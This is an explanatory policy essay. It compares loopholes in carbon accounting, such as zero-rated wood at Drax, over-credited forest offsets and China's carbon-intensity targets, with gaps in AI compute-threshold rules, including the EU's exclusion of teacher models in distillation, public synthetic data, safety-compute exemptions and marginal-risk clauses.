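Drax power station in Yorkshire was once Britain's largest coal plant. Between 2013 and 2018 its owner converted four of its six units to wood pellets, most of which now come from the United States. The think tank Ember estimates that the station emitted about 13 million tonnes of CO2 in 2024, more than any other site in the country, and received about £870 million in subsidies. Britain's emissions total excludes the CO2 from burning the wood.

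To qualify for the subsidies, Drax has to keep its supply-chain emissions below a limit. These include emissions from drying, processing and shipping the pellets, but not from burning them. Drax also has to show that its wood comes from sustainable sources. In 2024 the National Audit Office, which examines government spending, concluded that the government could not show its checks on sustainability were good enough. Later that year Drax agreed to pay £25 million after the energy regulator, Ofgem, found that it had not kept adequate data on the types of wood it bought from Canada. Ofgem found no evidence that Drax had received subsidies it was not entitled to. In August 2025 the Financial Conduct Authority began investigating what the company had told investors about its wood.

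In February 2025 the government offered Drax a new deal for April 2027 to March 2031. The station will run at no more than 27% of its capacity, all of its wood will have to be sustainable (up from 70%), and the government expects the subsidy to fall by half. Burning less wood will reduce emissions at the chimney, but the wood Drax still burns will continue to count as zero emissions.

The EU has also tightened its conditions on wood burning, but it still counts emissions from wood that meets the criteria as zero, so burning that wood requires no allowances. Under the EU's 2023 renewable energy directive, governments may no longer give direct financial support for burning stumps, roots, or logs good enough for sawmills. The directive also rules out most new support for plants that burn forest wood only for electricity.

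Drax could benefit from the zero rating without hiding any emissions. Its poor data on Canadian wood was a separate problem, and the official figure would still have been zero with perfect records.

### How a large model teaches a small one

In AI, distillation means training one model, the student, on the outputs of another, usually larger model, the teacher. In one version, both models process the same text. After "The cat sat on the", the teacher might give "mat" a probability of 50%, "sofa" 20% and "Tuesday" almost nothing. The training algorithm adjusts the student until its probabilities are similar. The teacher's probabilities are called soft labels, and the student learns more from them than from the single word that came next in the text. In another version, the teacher writes new text and the student trains on that.

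An article by Epoch AI and policy writers at Google DeepMind, a developer with an interest in these rules, lists three uses of compute in distillation: training the student, training the teacher and running the teacher to produce its outputs. DistilBERT, an early distilled model, kept 97% of its teacher's capabilities with 40% fewer parameters and took 3% as much compute to train as its teacher.

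### From the draft to the final guidelines

The Commission's rule on teacher models became clear only in the final version of its guidelines. The AI Office's draft did not mention distillation. It proposed counting activities "directly feeding into" a model's training, such as generating synthetic data, and excluding work done before the main pre-training run, such as prototypes and small test runs.

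Casper, Bailey and Schreier took this to mean that teacher models counted, and they supported counting them. That reading is reasonable, since a teacher contributes quite directly to its student's training. But a developer could have argued that the teacher was earlier work because its training finished before the student's began.

In July 2025 the European Commission decided the matter in the developers' favour. Its final list of compute that "need not be included" covers the training of any parent model used in distillation. The Commission explained why it excluded public synthetic data, but gave no reason for excluding parent models.

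One possible reason is that a company that distils another firm's model may not know how much compute went into it. Another is that a large teacher might have ten students, including one small enough to run on a phone, and all of the teacher's compute would count towards each student's total. If the teacher took 5 × 10^25 FLOP to train, every student would be above the EU's threshold, however weak it was.

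Preventing double counting is a weaker reason for the exemption with distilled models than with wood burning. Countries' inventories are meant to add up to a world total, so counting a tonne twice makes that total wrong. Under the AI Act, nobody adds up the compute totals of different models. The Commission compares each one with the threshold of 10^25 floating-point operations, and a developer whose distilled model is harmless can argue that it should be exempt.

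### A student at 6 × 10^24 FLOP

Suppose a developer trains a teacher model with 5 × 10^25 FLOP, five times the EU threshold. The developer then uses 4 × 10^24 FLOP to train a student model with 22 billion parameters on 30 trillion tokens. Some of those tokens are private text that the teacher generated using another 2 × 10^24 FLOP. The Commission counts the compute used to generate this text but not the compute used to train the teacher, so the student's total is 6 × 10^24 FLOP, which is below the threshold. Including the teacher's training would raise the total to 5.6 × 10^25 FLOP.

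The result also depends on the distillation method. Suppose the teacher has 300 billion parameters and produces soft labels for all 30 trillion tokens. Running a model takes about two operations per parameter for each token, so this would take 1.8 × 10^25 FLOP, more than four times as much as training the student. The Commission does not mention soft labels, but they look like private synthetic data, and its general rule is to count all compute that contributes to a model's capabilities.

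The developer could also save the soft labels while training the teacher, because the teacher has to predict its training text anyway. On a literal reading, the compute for those predictions belongs to the teacher's training and does not count.

| What the student learns from | Student's training (× 10^24 FLOP) | Teacher's outputs (× 10^24 FLOP) | Student's total (× 10^24 FLOP) |
|---|---|---|---|
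| Private text written by the teacher | 4 | 2 | 6 |
| The same text, made public | 4 | not counted | 4 |
| Soft labels produced separately | 4 | 18, if they count as synthetic data | 22 |
| Soft labels saved while training the teacher | 4 | not counted | 4 |

All four students learned from the same teacher, but only one is above the threshold of 10 × 10^24. Saving soft labels during the teacher's training requires the least compute from the developer overall, and it also gives one of the lowest official totals.

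Meta did something close to this with Llama 4. According to Epoch AI, it trained the two smaller models, Scout and Maverick, by distilling them from a much larger one, Behemoth. Meta said at the time that it had trained Maverick and Behemoth together, which spread out the compute needed to produce most of the soft labels. Meta's published model sizes suggest training compute of about 5 × 10^25 FLOP for Behemoth, 4 × 10^24 for Scout and 2 × 10^24 for Maverick. Meta released Scout and Maverick in April 2025, while it was still training Behemoth, and then postponed Behemoth's release.

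It cannot have done this to exploit an exclusion that the Commission published three months later. Small models are faster and cheaper to run, which is the simpler reason Epoch AI gives for distilling models.

Casper, Bailey and Schreier give DeepSeek-V3 as another example. The Chinese developer DeepSeek trained it partly on outputs from its reasoning model R1, but the widely quoted cost of $6 million leaves out R1's training. DeepSeek built R1 on V3's own base model, so only R1's later training is missing from V3's total. If Erben and colleagues are right that about 20% of R1's compute came after pre-training, adding it would raise V3's total by about a quarter, from roughly 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP to 4.1 × 10^24, which is still well below the EU threshold.

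### Where an unreleased teacher is counted

If the developer also sells the teacher in the EU, the teacher is counted separately and the developer must meet the full systemic-risk duties for it. The student is still not assessed separately, which could matter if the developer keeps the teacher on its own servers but lets anyone download the student. Even so, the Commission knows the teacher exists and what it can do.

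A teacher model used only inside the company may not be counted at all. The AI Act defines a provider as someone who develops a model and places it on the market. In the Commission's view, a model used only internally counts as on the market if the internal process is "essential for providing a product or service to third parties", or if it affects the rights of people in the EU. A regulator could argue that the teacher was essential because the student would not exist in its present form without it. The developer could answer that the student still works after the teacher is switched off, and that training models is research and development.

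Pistillo (2025), in *Internal deployment in the AI Act*, treats the act's coverage of internal models as an open question and examines two exceptions that a developer might use. One covers models made and used solely for scientific research and development, and the other covers research, testing and development before a model goes on the market.

A recital of the act supports the regulator. It exempts models used for purely internal processes, but adds that models with systemic risk "should always be subject to the relevant obligations". Recitals help courts interpret a law but do not themselves create duties. Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025), a law firm's comparison of the draft and final guidelines, notes that the AI Office had promised to clarify which duties apply during development, but that the final guidelines contain no significant explanation.

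When the same company makes both models, the Commission could also argue that the student is a later stage of its teacher, and therefore the same model, subject to the same duties. The Commission treats everything a developer does to a model after the main pre-training run as part of that model's lifecycle, and it mentions distillation among the techniques that make it hard to tell where one model ends and another begins. This argument works best for a student made by shrinking the teacher. A student with its own pre-training run, like the one in the example, looks more like a separate model, and the Commission's exclusion for teachers would make little sense if every student were part of its teacher.

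The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold as having systemic risk if its capabilities match those of the most advanced models. This could cover a strong student model, but the Commission would have to notice the model first, and the duties would begin only once the Commission had informed the developer. The designation also would not require the developer to assess the teacher model.

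California's SB 53 is less likely to miss an unreleased teacher, because many of its duties fall on the company, whether or not it ever sells the model that took it over the threshold. As Pistillo notes, the law also requires large developers to assess catastrophic risks from using their frontier models internally. The student may still be below the threshold, since the law's definition of a frontier model does not mention teachers.

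### Synthetic data that anyone can download

The Commission's exclusion for public synthetic data was also new in the final guidelines. In the draft, the AI Office recognised that a developer might not know how much compute another company had used to generate a dataset, and proposed accepting a reasonable estimate. The final guidelines still require developers to count the compute used to generate private synthetic data, but not public synthetic data.

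The Commission's reason, that such data is hard to tell apart from other public text, makes sense for text a developer finds online, but much less sense for text the developer put there itself. It does not distinguish between the two, or set a minimum time between publishing the data and training on it.

Casper, Bailey and Schreier would also exempt open resources, but they suggest that regulators might still count anything the developer itself released shortly before starting work on the model, for example within the previous six months. Otherwise, they warn, a company could publish a half-finished model and leave the compute used to train it out of the final total. The Commission's rule on reused weights already prevents this for models, so the gap remains only for data.

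Generating synthetic data can be a large part of a model's total compute. Epoch AI estimates that it took about a quarter of the pre-training compute budget for Microsoft's phi-4, though it calls phi-4 a relatively extreme case. Leaving out a teacher model can reduce the total much more, by nine-tenths in the example above.

### How serious the gap is

The Commission's exclusion of teacher models leaves a similar gap to zero-rated wood when the teacher is unreleased and the Commission does not treat it as being on the market. The gap is narrower because the Commission can still designate a strong student model, whereas wood burned in a British power station stays rated at zero even if the forest it came from never grows back.

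A developer that sells its teacher model in the EU gains little, since it has to test the teacher anyway. A company gains more if it keeps its most capable model to itself and sells only the students. It might then have no systemic-risk duties in the EU, though it would give up any revenue from selling the teacher.

Developers already train small models from much larger unreleased ones, as with Llama 4. But there is no documented case of a developer doing this to avoid the EU's duties, whereas Drax alone produces millions of tonnes of zero-rated CO2 every year. This motive would also be hard to prove, because distillation makes models so much cheaper to run that developers would use it even without the exclusion.

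## Giving credit for harm avoided: offsets and claims of reduced AI risk

Offset credits let a company subtract emissions that someone else claims to have avoided, whereas zero-rating leaves a real emission out of the account. AI laws have no offset credits, but a few rules and proposals would reward developers for risk they claim to have avoided, and those claims can be just as hard to check.

### Twenty credits for three tonnes

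Suppose a developer starts a project to protect a forest and predicts that, without it, clearing would release 100 tonnes of CO2. Satellite images later show that clearing released 80 tonnes, so the developer earns 20 credits. But if beef prices fell and ranchers lost interest in the land, clearing might have released only 83 tonnes without the project. In that case, the project avoided only 3 tonnes.

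An airline with a legal limit on its emissions buys the 20 credits, which allow it to emit 20 tonnes more than the limit. The airline emits the extra 20 tonnes, but the project reduced the forest's emissions by only 3 tonnes, so total emissions are 17 tonnes higher than they would have been without the project.

The full calculation also subtracts leakage, meaning emissions that the project pushes elsewhere. If ranchers clear the forest next door instead, releasing 2 tonnes, the developer should get only 18 credits, and the real saving falls to 1 tonne.

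Anyone with good satellite images can check the 80 tonnes. The 83 is what would have been emitted without protection, so researchers can only estimate it afterwards, by watching similar forests that nobody protected. The project developer chose its figure of 100 in advance, and a higher figure earned it more credits. The buyer has little reason to object, since generous baselines make credits plentiful and cheap.

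### How many credits were real

*Systematic assessment of the achieved emission reductions of carbon crediting projects* (Probst, Toetzke and colleagues, 2024) combined 14 studies of 2,346 projects. It included only studies with a credible comparison, such as similar land outside the project or the same factory before it joined the scheme. It applied the results to 972 million credits, about a fifth of all those issued. About 812 million of these probably represented no real reduction, a shortfall larger than Germany's annual emissions.

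| Project type | Share of credits that were real | Main problem |
|---|---|---|
| Destroying HFC-23, a waste gas | 68% | some factories made more gas to destroy |
| Preventing deforestation | 25% | baselines exaggerated the threat to the forest |
| Destroying SF6, another industrial gas | 16% | factories made much more gas to destroy |
| Efficient cookstoves | 11% | developers overstated how much fuel the stoves saved |
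| Wind farms in China | no significant reduction, counted as 0% | companies would have built the farms anyway |
| Forest management in the United States | no significant reduction, counted as 0% | owners enrolled forests they were already logging lightly |

The wind farms generated clean electricity, but the credits do not seem to have caused anyone to build them. One of the studies compared Chinese wind farms that sold credits with others that did not, and found no evidence that those selling credits had been less profitable investments. A wind farm earns most of its money from electricity, so the small, unpredictable income from credits rarely determines whether a bank will lend to it.

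These percentages are uncertain. Two research groups studied the same 26 forest projects, and one estimated that 10.5% of the credits were real while the other estimated 18.5%. Their estimates for individual projects agreed only moderately. Counting a statistically insignificant reduction as zero could also hide a small real one. But Probst and colleagues did not allow for forests that later burn down or for two projects claiming the same tonne, and either would lower the percentages. The average for a large group of projects is therefore more reliable than the figure for any one project.

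### Forests that were safer than they looked

Most credits for preventing deforestation come from projects known as REDD+, short for reducing emissions from deforestation and forest degradation. Until recently, a developer typically picked a "reference area", measured how fast people had been clearing it, and used a model to predict how fast they would clear the project's own forest.

West and colleagues (2023), in *Action needed to make carbon offsets from forest conservation work*, checked these predictions at 26 sites in six countries. They compared deforestation in each project with deforestation in a synthetic control, a mixture of unprotected places weighted to resemble the project and its history of deforestation. Most projects had not significantly reduced deforestation, and the rest had reduced it by much less than they claimed. Only 18 of the sites had published enough about their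 baselines for a full comparison, according to Mongabay's *REDD projects falling far short of claimed carbon cuts, study finds* (2023).

In 2025 Tang and colleagues used the same method on 66 project units. According to a summary by iDiv, a German biodiversity research centre, 21 units lost significantly less forest than their controls and 11 lost more. Most projects in Colombia had claimed a deforestation risk more than ten times the researchers' estimate. The projects had received up to 228 million credits by the end of 2022, of which about 35 million probably represented real reductions.

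Verra, the registry that certified these projects, hosts a rebuttal titled *A non-dogmatic critique of West et al. (2023)* (2023). It points out that the study covered only 26 of the 93 projects then registered, and alleges serious flaws in the study's method. Others in the industry argue that researchers rely on global satellite maps, which miss deforestation that the projects' own maps detect.

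Swinfield, Williams and colleagues (2026), in *Learning lessons from over-crediting to ensure additionality in forest carbon credits*, tested the argument about maps. In 36 project areas, a widely used satellite dataset showed more deforestation than the projects had reported. The median rate was 0.26% a year in the satellite data and 0.17% in the projects' reports. They could not repeat the test in the reference areas, because projects rarely publish deforestation rates for them, but they saw no reason to expect the opposite result there.

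A better objection is that the projects and their controls might differ in some unmeasured way, such as land value. *Unobserved confounders cannot explain over-crediting in avoided deforestation carbon projects* examines 23 projects and rejects this explanation, but acknowledges that errors in the statistical models could still account for some of the gap.

Swinfield and colleagues also looked for the cause of the inflated baselines. One project in Peru had a reference area right next to it, but the reference area was much less remote. Its average point was 14 hours' travel from the nearest healthcare, a rough measure of remoteness, compared with more than 25 hours for the project. Trees covered 78% of the reference area and 95% of the project. Loggers and farmers tend to clear land they can reach, so the reference area was always likely to lose more forest than the project.

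The same bias appeared repeatedly among the 17 projects that published maps of their reference areas. The models that predicted future clearing from past clearing probably inflated the baselines even more, although the researchers stress that they are uncertain how much each cause contributed. Developers could also choose among several approved methods, and for most projects a different method or different settings would have produced a more believable number.

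Across all 44 projects in the analysis, developers claimed 10.7 times as much avoided deforestation as the independent estimates supported. Without nine large projects, the ratio falls to about 4. But 36 of the 44 projects did slow deforestation to some degree, though the effect was often too small to be statistically significant. The University of Cambridge's *Carbon credits have enabled vital protection of tropical forests* quotes one of the researchers, Julia Jones, as saying that bad credits "do not necessarily mean" bad projects.

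### Picking the right forest in California

California tried to prevent developers from inventing their own baselines. Its carbon market lets polluters use credits from forests across the United States. The state sets a minimum baseline for each region from the average carbon in forests of a similar type. The owner of a forest with more carbon than its baseline receives credits for the difference, on the theory that the owner could otherwise have logged it down to that level.

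Owners still describe how they would log the forest without the credits, and nearly all say they would log as heavily as the rules allow. Badgley, Freeman and colleagues (2021) found in *Systematic over-crediting in California's forest carbon offsets program* that 89% of these baselines were within 5% of the regional average. According to one project's documents, its developer used an optimisation program to get as close to that average as possible.

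The average was the larger problem. In the Southern Cascades region, the state combined wet forests near the coast, which hold about 150 tonnes of CO2 per acre, with drier inland forests, which hold between 100 and 121. The combined average was 122 tonnes. The region's projects cluster in the wet forests, where an ordinary acre could therefore earn about 28 credits even if its owner had never intended to cut down a tree. On 10,000 acres, that is about 280,000 credits, worth nearly $4 million at the price Badgley and colleagues used.

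One project in New Mexico consisted mainly of Douglas fir and ponderosa pine, but the rules allowed it to register as a sparse woodland, whose official average was zero tonnes of carbon per acre. It earned 4.4 million credits. Compared with forests of the same species, it held less carbon than average and should have earned no credits.

Badgley and colleagues replaced the regional averages with averages for each project's own mix of trees. They estimated that 30 million of the 102 million credits they examined, or 29%, were excess, though a few projects had received too few. Their estimate is much lower than the 100% that Probst and colleagues imply for American forest management because they corrected only the averages and did not ask whether the owners would have logged their forests without the credits. Researchers who compared logging before and after enrolment, and inside and outside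 the projects, found no significant change overall.

Economists call this adverse selection, and it can happen without anyone lying. If the state offers every owner the same baseline, the offer is worth most to owners whose forests already exceed that baseline, so they are the ones who sign up. A baseline that is accurate on average for the region is therefore too low for the forests that enroll.

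### Making gas in order to destroy it

Factories that make HCFC-22, a refrigerant, also produce a waste gas called HFC-23. It is such a strong greenhouse gas that destroying one tonne earned 11,700 credits under the Kyoto Protocol. According to Carbon Pulse's *HFC-23 CDM projects may not be that bad after all, study suggests*, destruction cost less than €1 per credit, while credits sold for more than €24 at their peak in 2008. Even at €10 per credit, a factory would receive €117,000 for destroying a tonne of HFC-23, which cost less than €11,700.

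In this case the factory could raise its own baseline, because the more HFC-23 it made, the more it could claim to have kept out of the air. Schneider's *Perverse incentives under the CDM* (2011) examined factories in the Clean Development Mechanism, the Kyoto scheme for projects in developing countries, and found that they made significantly less HFC-23 when they could not claim credits for it.

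The Russian record is starker. In *Perverse effects of carbon markets on HFC-23 and SF6 abatement projects*, Schneider and Kollmuss (2015) studied factories in a sister scheme for countries with their own emissions limits. Carbon Pulse reports in *Three-quarters of JI offsets unlikely to have led to GHG cuts* that three large projects removed safeguards from their project documents in 2011 and raised their production of waste gas to unprecedented levels. SF6 waste production reached as much as 85 times the standard international estimate. In The Daily Star's *Carbon credits like 'printing money'*, Kollmuss says the researchers cannot prove fraud and can only point to the timing.

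The extra credits harmed the climate by allowing other companies to emit more. The extra gas did little harm because the factories destroyed it.

HFC-23 still has the best score in the table above, because almost no factory would have paid to destroy the gas without the credits. A less critical study by the research institute Resources for the Future found that some factories had raised their output during the years that set their baselines and received too many credits, while others had received too few, so the errors may have cancelled out. If they did, the total for the scheme in developing countries would be about right, but that would not justify what the Russian factories did, or a rule that paid companies for making more of the gas they had promised to destroy.

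### Repairing offsets or ending them

Reformers want baselines to be set by people who don't profit from them. Newer rules for REDD+ base them on average deforestation across a whole jurisdiction over the previous five or six years, using data from independent firms. This removes the hand-picked reference area but still assumes that the future will resemble the past. Swinfield and colleagues note that in jurisdictions without such schemes, actual deforestation has differed from similar predictions by as much as 100%. Governments that expect clearing to slow anyway also have the most to gain from joining. Swinfield and colleagues would issue credits only after comparing each project with matched forests over the same years.

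Accurate baselines would make credits much more expensive. If a project sold 107,000 credits at $5 each and only about 10,000 were real, it would have to sell those for $53.50 each to earn the same income. Swinfield and colleagues accept the higher price as the true cost of protecting forests.

In *Are Carbon Offsets Fixable?*, Romm, Lezak and Alshamsi (2025) are much less hopeful. In their review, the most widely used programmes often overstated their effect by a factor of five to ten or more, and the same problems persisted after repeated attempts at reform. *Carbon offsets have failed 25 years and most should be phased out*, from the Smith School of Enterprise and the Environment, reports their conclusion that only credits for permanently removing and storing carbon should be kept. Lezak blames "systematic, deep-seated problems" rather than a few dishonest sellers.

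Some companies and standard-setters favour a third option, which 10 New Insights in Climate Science's *Carbon credit markets* describes as treating credits as contributions. A company would pay for a forest project but subtract nothing from its own emissions. In the example at the start, the airline would stay within its limit and total emissions would fall by 3 tonnes instead of rising by 17. The project developer's claim of 20 tonnes would still be wrong, but no one could use it to emit more. However, companies may pay less if they can't count the credits against their own emissions.

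Romm and colleagues have the better argument about credits that permit extra emissions, since 25 years of reforms have not produced a reliable baseline. Their evidence is a much weaker argument against paying for forests. The damage from an unreliable claim of reduced emissions depends on what the claim allows the buyer to do, and the same is true of claims about AI risk.

### Where AI rules reward avoided risk

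A plain compute threshold does not allow offsets. A model trained with 2 × 10^25 FLOP is above the EU's threshold however much its developer spends on safety, and the developer cannot lower that total by buying a certificate from a more careful developer. A rule needs a baseline only if it lets a developer do less because it has made its model safer, or because the model is less dangerous than its compute suggests.

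#### A discount on compute permits

The closest match to an offset is still a proposal. In *What carbon markets can teach us about governing frontier AI*, an article for the World Economic Forum, Christoph suggests that a regulator cap the total compute available for high-stakes training runs and issue tradable permits for it. Independent evaluations would help set a risk multiplier for each developer, so that one with strong safeguards and a low risk of misuse would need fewer permits than a careless one for the same amount of compute. The regulator would enforce the scheme through random audits and rising penalties.

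Suppose a developer holds permits for 20 units of compute and an evaluation gives it a multiplier of 0.5. It then needs only 10 permits, so it sells the other 10 to a rival with a multiplier of 1, which trains with 10 more units. Assume, as a simplification, that risk rises in proportion to compute. If the safeguards halve the developer's risk, the total is 10 + 10 = 20, the same as for 20 units without special safeguards. But if they cut it by only a tenth, the total is 18 + 10 = 28. The regulator has then allowed 40% more risk than it intended, for much the same reason that the airline's credits raised emissions.

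The regulator would set the baseline by deciding what a multiplier of 1 means, and the evaluators would supply the evidence. Unlike anyone studying a forest, they could observe both cases directly, by testing the same model with its safeguards on and off. They might find, for instance, that a safeguard blocks 95% of a set of dangerous requests. But they would still have to guess how much harm this avoided, because the test doesn't measure how many real attackers would have tried or how many would have found a way around the safeguard.

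If the discount depended on how much a developer had improved its model, the developer could start with a careless version to earn a larger discount, much as a factory could start with more waste gas. Christoph's wording suggests rewarding low risk itself, which would avoid this problem. He also acknowledges that carbon markets suffered from questionable offsets.

#### Arguing that a model is not among the best

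The EU already has a rule that depends on a comparison. A developer whose model exceeds 10^25 FLOP can try to rebut the presumption of systemic risk by showing that the model does not match the most advanced models. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, the extra duties end once the Commission tells the developer that it accepts the argument. If the Commission rejects the argument, the duties apply from the moment the model met the threshold, so a weak argument does not postpone them.

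The baseline here is a group of real models that the Commission, or anyone else with access, can test. A developer could still choose tests on which its model does badly, or make little effort to bring out the model's abilities. A sensible regulator would run its own tests before agreeing with the developer.

The baseline also moves as developers release stronger models. Suppose a model matches the best models on the day of its release. A year later, after rivals have released much stronger ones, another developer releases a model exactly as capable as the first. That developer has a good argument that its model is not among the most advanced, although an attacker could do just as much harm with it as with the first. This drift happens without any gaming, and it may even be what the legislators wanted, since they aimed the duties at the frontier. But it means that a successful rebuttal shows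 only that a model is behind the best, and such a model can still be dangerous.

Unlike undercounting, a successful rebuttal removes the duties no matter how far the model is above the threshold. It is unclear whether any developer has attempted a rebuttal.

#### Compute spent only on safety

Casper, Bailey and Schreier's *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* proposes an exemption for work done only to reduce risks to society, such as removing images of child abuse from the training data, training a model to refuse criminal requests and testing it for threats to national security. The exemption would remove the incentive Microsoft warned about, to skip safety work to stay below a threshold.

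It is hard to identify compute that was used only for safety. Developers often train a model on human ratings of its answers, and this training can teach it both to refuse a request for a bomb recipe and to follow ordinary instructions better. To exclude that compute, the developer has to claim that the model would have been just as capable without it, though nobody trained that version of the model. Casper, Bailey and Schreier recognise the risk of "safetywashing", or passing off work on capabilities as work on safety, and would require a rigorous justification that outsiders could audit.

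The developer would therefore set the baseline, and an auditor or regulator would check it. An auditor could ask the developer to train a small model with and without the disputed step and compare the results, though small models do not always behave like large ones. Training the full model twice would give stronger evidence but would usually cost far too much.

Excluding safety training from a model's compute total could not do as much damage as the forest credits did, even with a generous auditor. A developer can exclude only operations its chips performed, whereas a forest owner could earn millions of credits for trees that nobody was going to cut down. If a developer uses 10.5 × 10^24 FLOP on a model, including 0.6 × 10^24 on safety training, the exclusion can lower the total only to 9.9 × 10^24.

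#### Judging risk against what rivals have released

Some AI developers' policies take account of a model's marginal risk, meaning the risk it adds to what is already possible. In the April 2025 version of its Preparedness Framework, OpenAI said that it might relax its safety requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It promised to first confirm that the risks had changed, announce the decision publicly, and check that relaxing the requirements would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. Under Meta's February 2025 framework, a model reached the highest risk level only if it would uniquely enable one of the catastrophes the framework listed.

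It is reasonable to judge a model by the risk it adds to what is already available. If anyone can already download a model that explains how to make a particular toxin, withholding an equally capable one does little to stop poisoners and deprives everyone else of its benefits. A policy that ignored what rivals had released would also penalise the most careful company for the behaviour of the least careful.

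But the baseline includes the risk that other developers have already created, and each new release can raise it. Suppose ten companies release models one after another, and each accepts a 4% increase in the risk of a serious attack over the level earlier models created. Every company can truthfully call its own contribution small, but after the tenth release the risk is 48% higher than at the start. Forest baselines at least have to refer to a forest that would otherwise have disappeared, whereas here each developer's release helps to justify the next one.

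The comparison can also go out of date if the rival's model comes to pose less risk. A rival that offers its model only through its own servers can later add safeguards or withdraw it. A developer that has let people download an equally dangerous model can't take it back. The model that the developer said added little risk then becomes the main source of risk. Similarly, a forest can burn and release its stored carbon after a polluter has used the credits for storing it.

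The developer sets this baseline itself. Outsiders can test rival models that are on the market, but they can't easily test unreleased ones or find out which model an attacker would have used instead. The most useful check would be to assess both how much harm each model makes possible by itself and how much it adds to the harm existing models already make possible. A company could still use the added harm to decide on a release, but the total for each model would show how far the baseline had risen.

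These policies began as voluntary promises, but large developers in California must now follow the risk plans they publish. A developer whose plan contains a clause like OpenAI's could relax its safeguards under that clause and argue that it is still following the plan. The state would then be enforcing a baseline that the developer wrote.

### How far the offset failure carries over

This gap exists in policies based on marginal risk, where the developer both chooses the comparison and judges the result, but not in thresholds based only on compute. The EU's right of rebuttal has a narrower version of the gap, because the Commission decides and can test the models used for comparison. Christoph's permits and the exclusion for safety work would create new gaps if a government adopted them. The permits would be more dangerous, because one developer's exaggerated safety claims would allow another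 to train more.

A developer can gain a lot from a successful rebuttal or a relaxed safeguard, even if its model is far above a threshold. But there is no documented case of a developer escaping a legal duty by exaggerating the risk it had avoided. Carbon offset markets had hundreds of millions of doubtful credits before anyone measured the problem properly, partly because regulators accepted sellers' baselines before looking for comparisons. AI regulators can still look for comparisons before accepting developers' baselines, and the comparison is much easier to make for safeguards that a tester can switch off.

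## Choosing a fixed limit or a ratio: intensity targets and algorithmic efficiency

A government can count every tonne correctly and still let emissions rise if its target limits emissions per unit of economic output instead of total emissions. AI laws avoid this mistake by setting a fixed number of operations. But developers get more capability out of each operation every year, so 10^25 FLOP can produce a more capable model in 2026 than it could in 2023.

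### How intensity can fall while emissions rise

A country's carbon intensity is its CO2 emissions divided by its economic output. Rearranging that gives:

emissions = intensity × output

Suppose a country with an economy of $100 billion emits 100 million tonnes of CO2, an intensity of 1 kilogram per dollar. Its government promises to cut intensity by 18% in five years and meets that target, reaching 0.82 kilograms per dollar. Meanwhile the economy grows by 5% a year, to about $128 billion. The country now emits 0.82 × 128, or about 105 million tonnes, which is 5% more than before. Emissions would have fallen only if the economy had grown by less than 22% over the five years, or about 4% a year.

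### China's two results

China has based its climate pledges on carbon intensity since 2009, and in its plan for 2021 to 2025 the government promised to cut it by 18%. *China's new carbon metric leaves Germany-sized gap in its emissions* (Myllyvirta, 2026) compares two official accounts of the result. The cuts that the government reported each year came to 12.4% in total, but in March 2026, in its next five-year plan, it reported a cut of 17.7% for the same period.

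These figures imply that the economy grew by about 30%. With that growth, a 12.4% cut in intensity means emissions rose by 14% (0.876 × 1.30 = 1.14), and a 17.7% cut means they rose by 7%. The difference is about 730 million tonnes a year, roughly what Germany emits. Even if China had met its target, its emissions would have been almost 7% higher than in 2020.

The government had changed what it counted. The old measure covered all fossil fuels, including those that chemical plants use as raw material, but left out the CO2 that cement works release by heating limestone. The new one appears to leave out the raw material and include emissions from cement and other industrial processes. The government has not published the full definition, so Myllyvirta inferred it from a footnote. Both changes improved the result, because cement production fell by 30% as China's property market slumped, while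 raw material for chemicals grew from 7% to 13% of fossil fuel use.

Even so, they explain only about half of the gap. Under the old measure, yearly emissions rose by 1,430 million tonnes. Myllyvirta estimates that the new scope should reduce the rise to 1,070 million, but the government's figure implies 690 million. Either the new definition leaves out some other source of CO2, or statisticians are missing emissions that it covers. Chemical plants are a likely source of the discrepancy, because about 70% of the carbon in coal escapes when they turn it into ingredients for plastics.

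Dialogue Earth, an environmental news site, welcomes the new scope's inclusion of growing emissions from coal-based chemicals, though it acknowledges that the timing makes the 2021–2025 result look better. That is a fair argument for using the new measure from now on, but it doesn't justify comparing a result on the new measure with a target set on the old one. China could have recalculated its target to match, much as a company recalculates its base year after selling an oil field. There is no proof that officials changed the definition to hide a failure, but the change increased the reported cut by more than five percentage points without affecting actual emissions.

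Carbon Brief's *China's CO2 emissions have now been 'flat or falling' for 21 months* independently estimates the cut at 12%, much closer to the old figure, and calculates that China would need a further cut of around 23% by 2030 to keep its pledge under the Paris Agreement. The LSE notes that the government instead chose 17%, on the revised definition. If the economy grows by 4.5% a year, a 23% cut in intensity would reduce emissions by 4%, while a 17% cut would let them rise by 3%.

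China is moving slowly towards absolute limits. According to Carbon Brief's *What does China's 15th 'five-year plan' mean for climate change?*, the government suggested a cap on total emissions in its plan for 2021 to 2025 and followed this in 2024 with "dual control of carbon", which covers both intensity and total emissions. But the plan for 2026 to 2030 contains no cap. Climate Action Tracker's *China's 15th five year plan* criticises the government for this, because an intensity target allows emissions to keep rising.

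China has also promised that its emissions will peak before 2030 and that its greenhouse gas emissions will be 7–10% below their peak by 2035. These targets limit total emissions, but they depend on the same statistics. Myllyvirta warns that if the new figures miss part of the chemical industry's emissions, China could officially reach its peak while its real emissions are still growing.

### The case for a ratio

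Governments have good reasons to prefer ratios, mainly that nobody can predict economic growth. Suppose the imaginary country above had capped its emissions at 105 million tonnes. If its economy grew by 10%, it could stay under the cap by cutting intensity by 5%, which might happen without any policy. If the economy grew by 40%, it would need to cut intensity by 25%, and the government might well abandon the cap.

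A fixed limit can turn out to be undemanding. Under the Kyoto Protocol, Russia agreed to keep its emissions at their 1990 level. Its economy had shrunk drastically after the collapse of the Soviet Union, so it had an enormous, unearned surplus of emission rights.

The other reason is fairness. India emits about 2 tonnes of CO2 per person a year and the United States about 14, so a freeze on total emissions would be much harder on Indians, many of whom still use very little energy. An intensity target lets a poor country grow while it becomes more efficient. The argument is weaker for China, which now emits more per person than the EU.

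But warming depends on total emissions. If its economy grows faster than expected, a country with a cap has to pay for deeper cuts, while one with an intensity target can emit more.

### More capability from the same compute

A similar multiplication applies to AI models:

effective compute = training compute × algorithmic efficiency

Algorithmic efficiency is how little compute developers need to reach a given level of capability, relative to a starting date. Effective compute is the amount they would have needed to reach the same capability with that date's methods. If a developer trains a model with 4 × 10^24 FLOP, using methods five times as efficient as those of 2023, the model's effective compute is 2 × 10^25 FLOP in 2023 terms.

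A government that sets an intensity target limits emissions per unit of output, but output can still grow. A regulator that sets a compute threshold fixes the amount of compute instead, and developers can still get more capability from each unit of it as algorithms improve.

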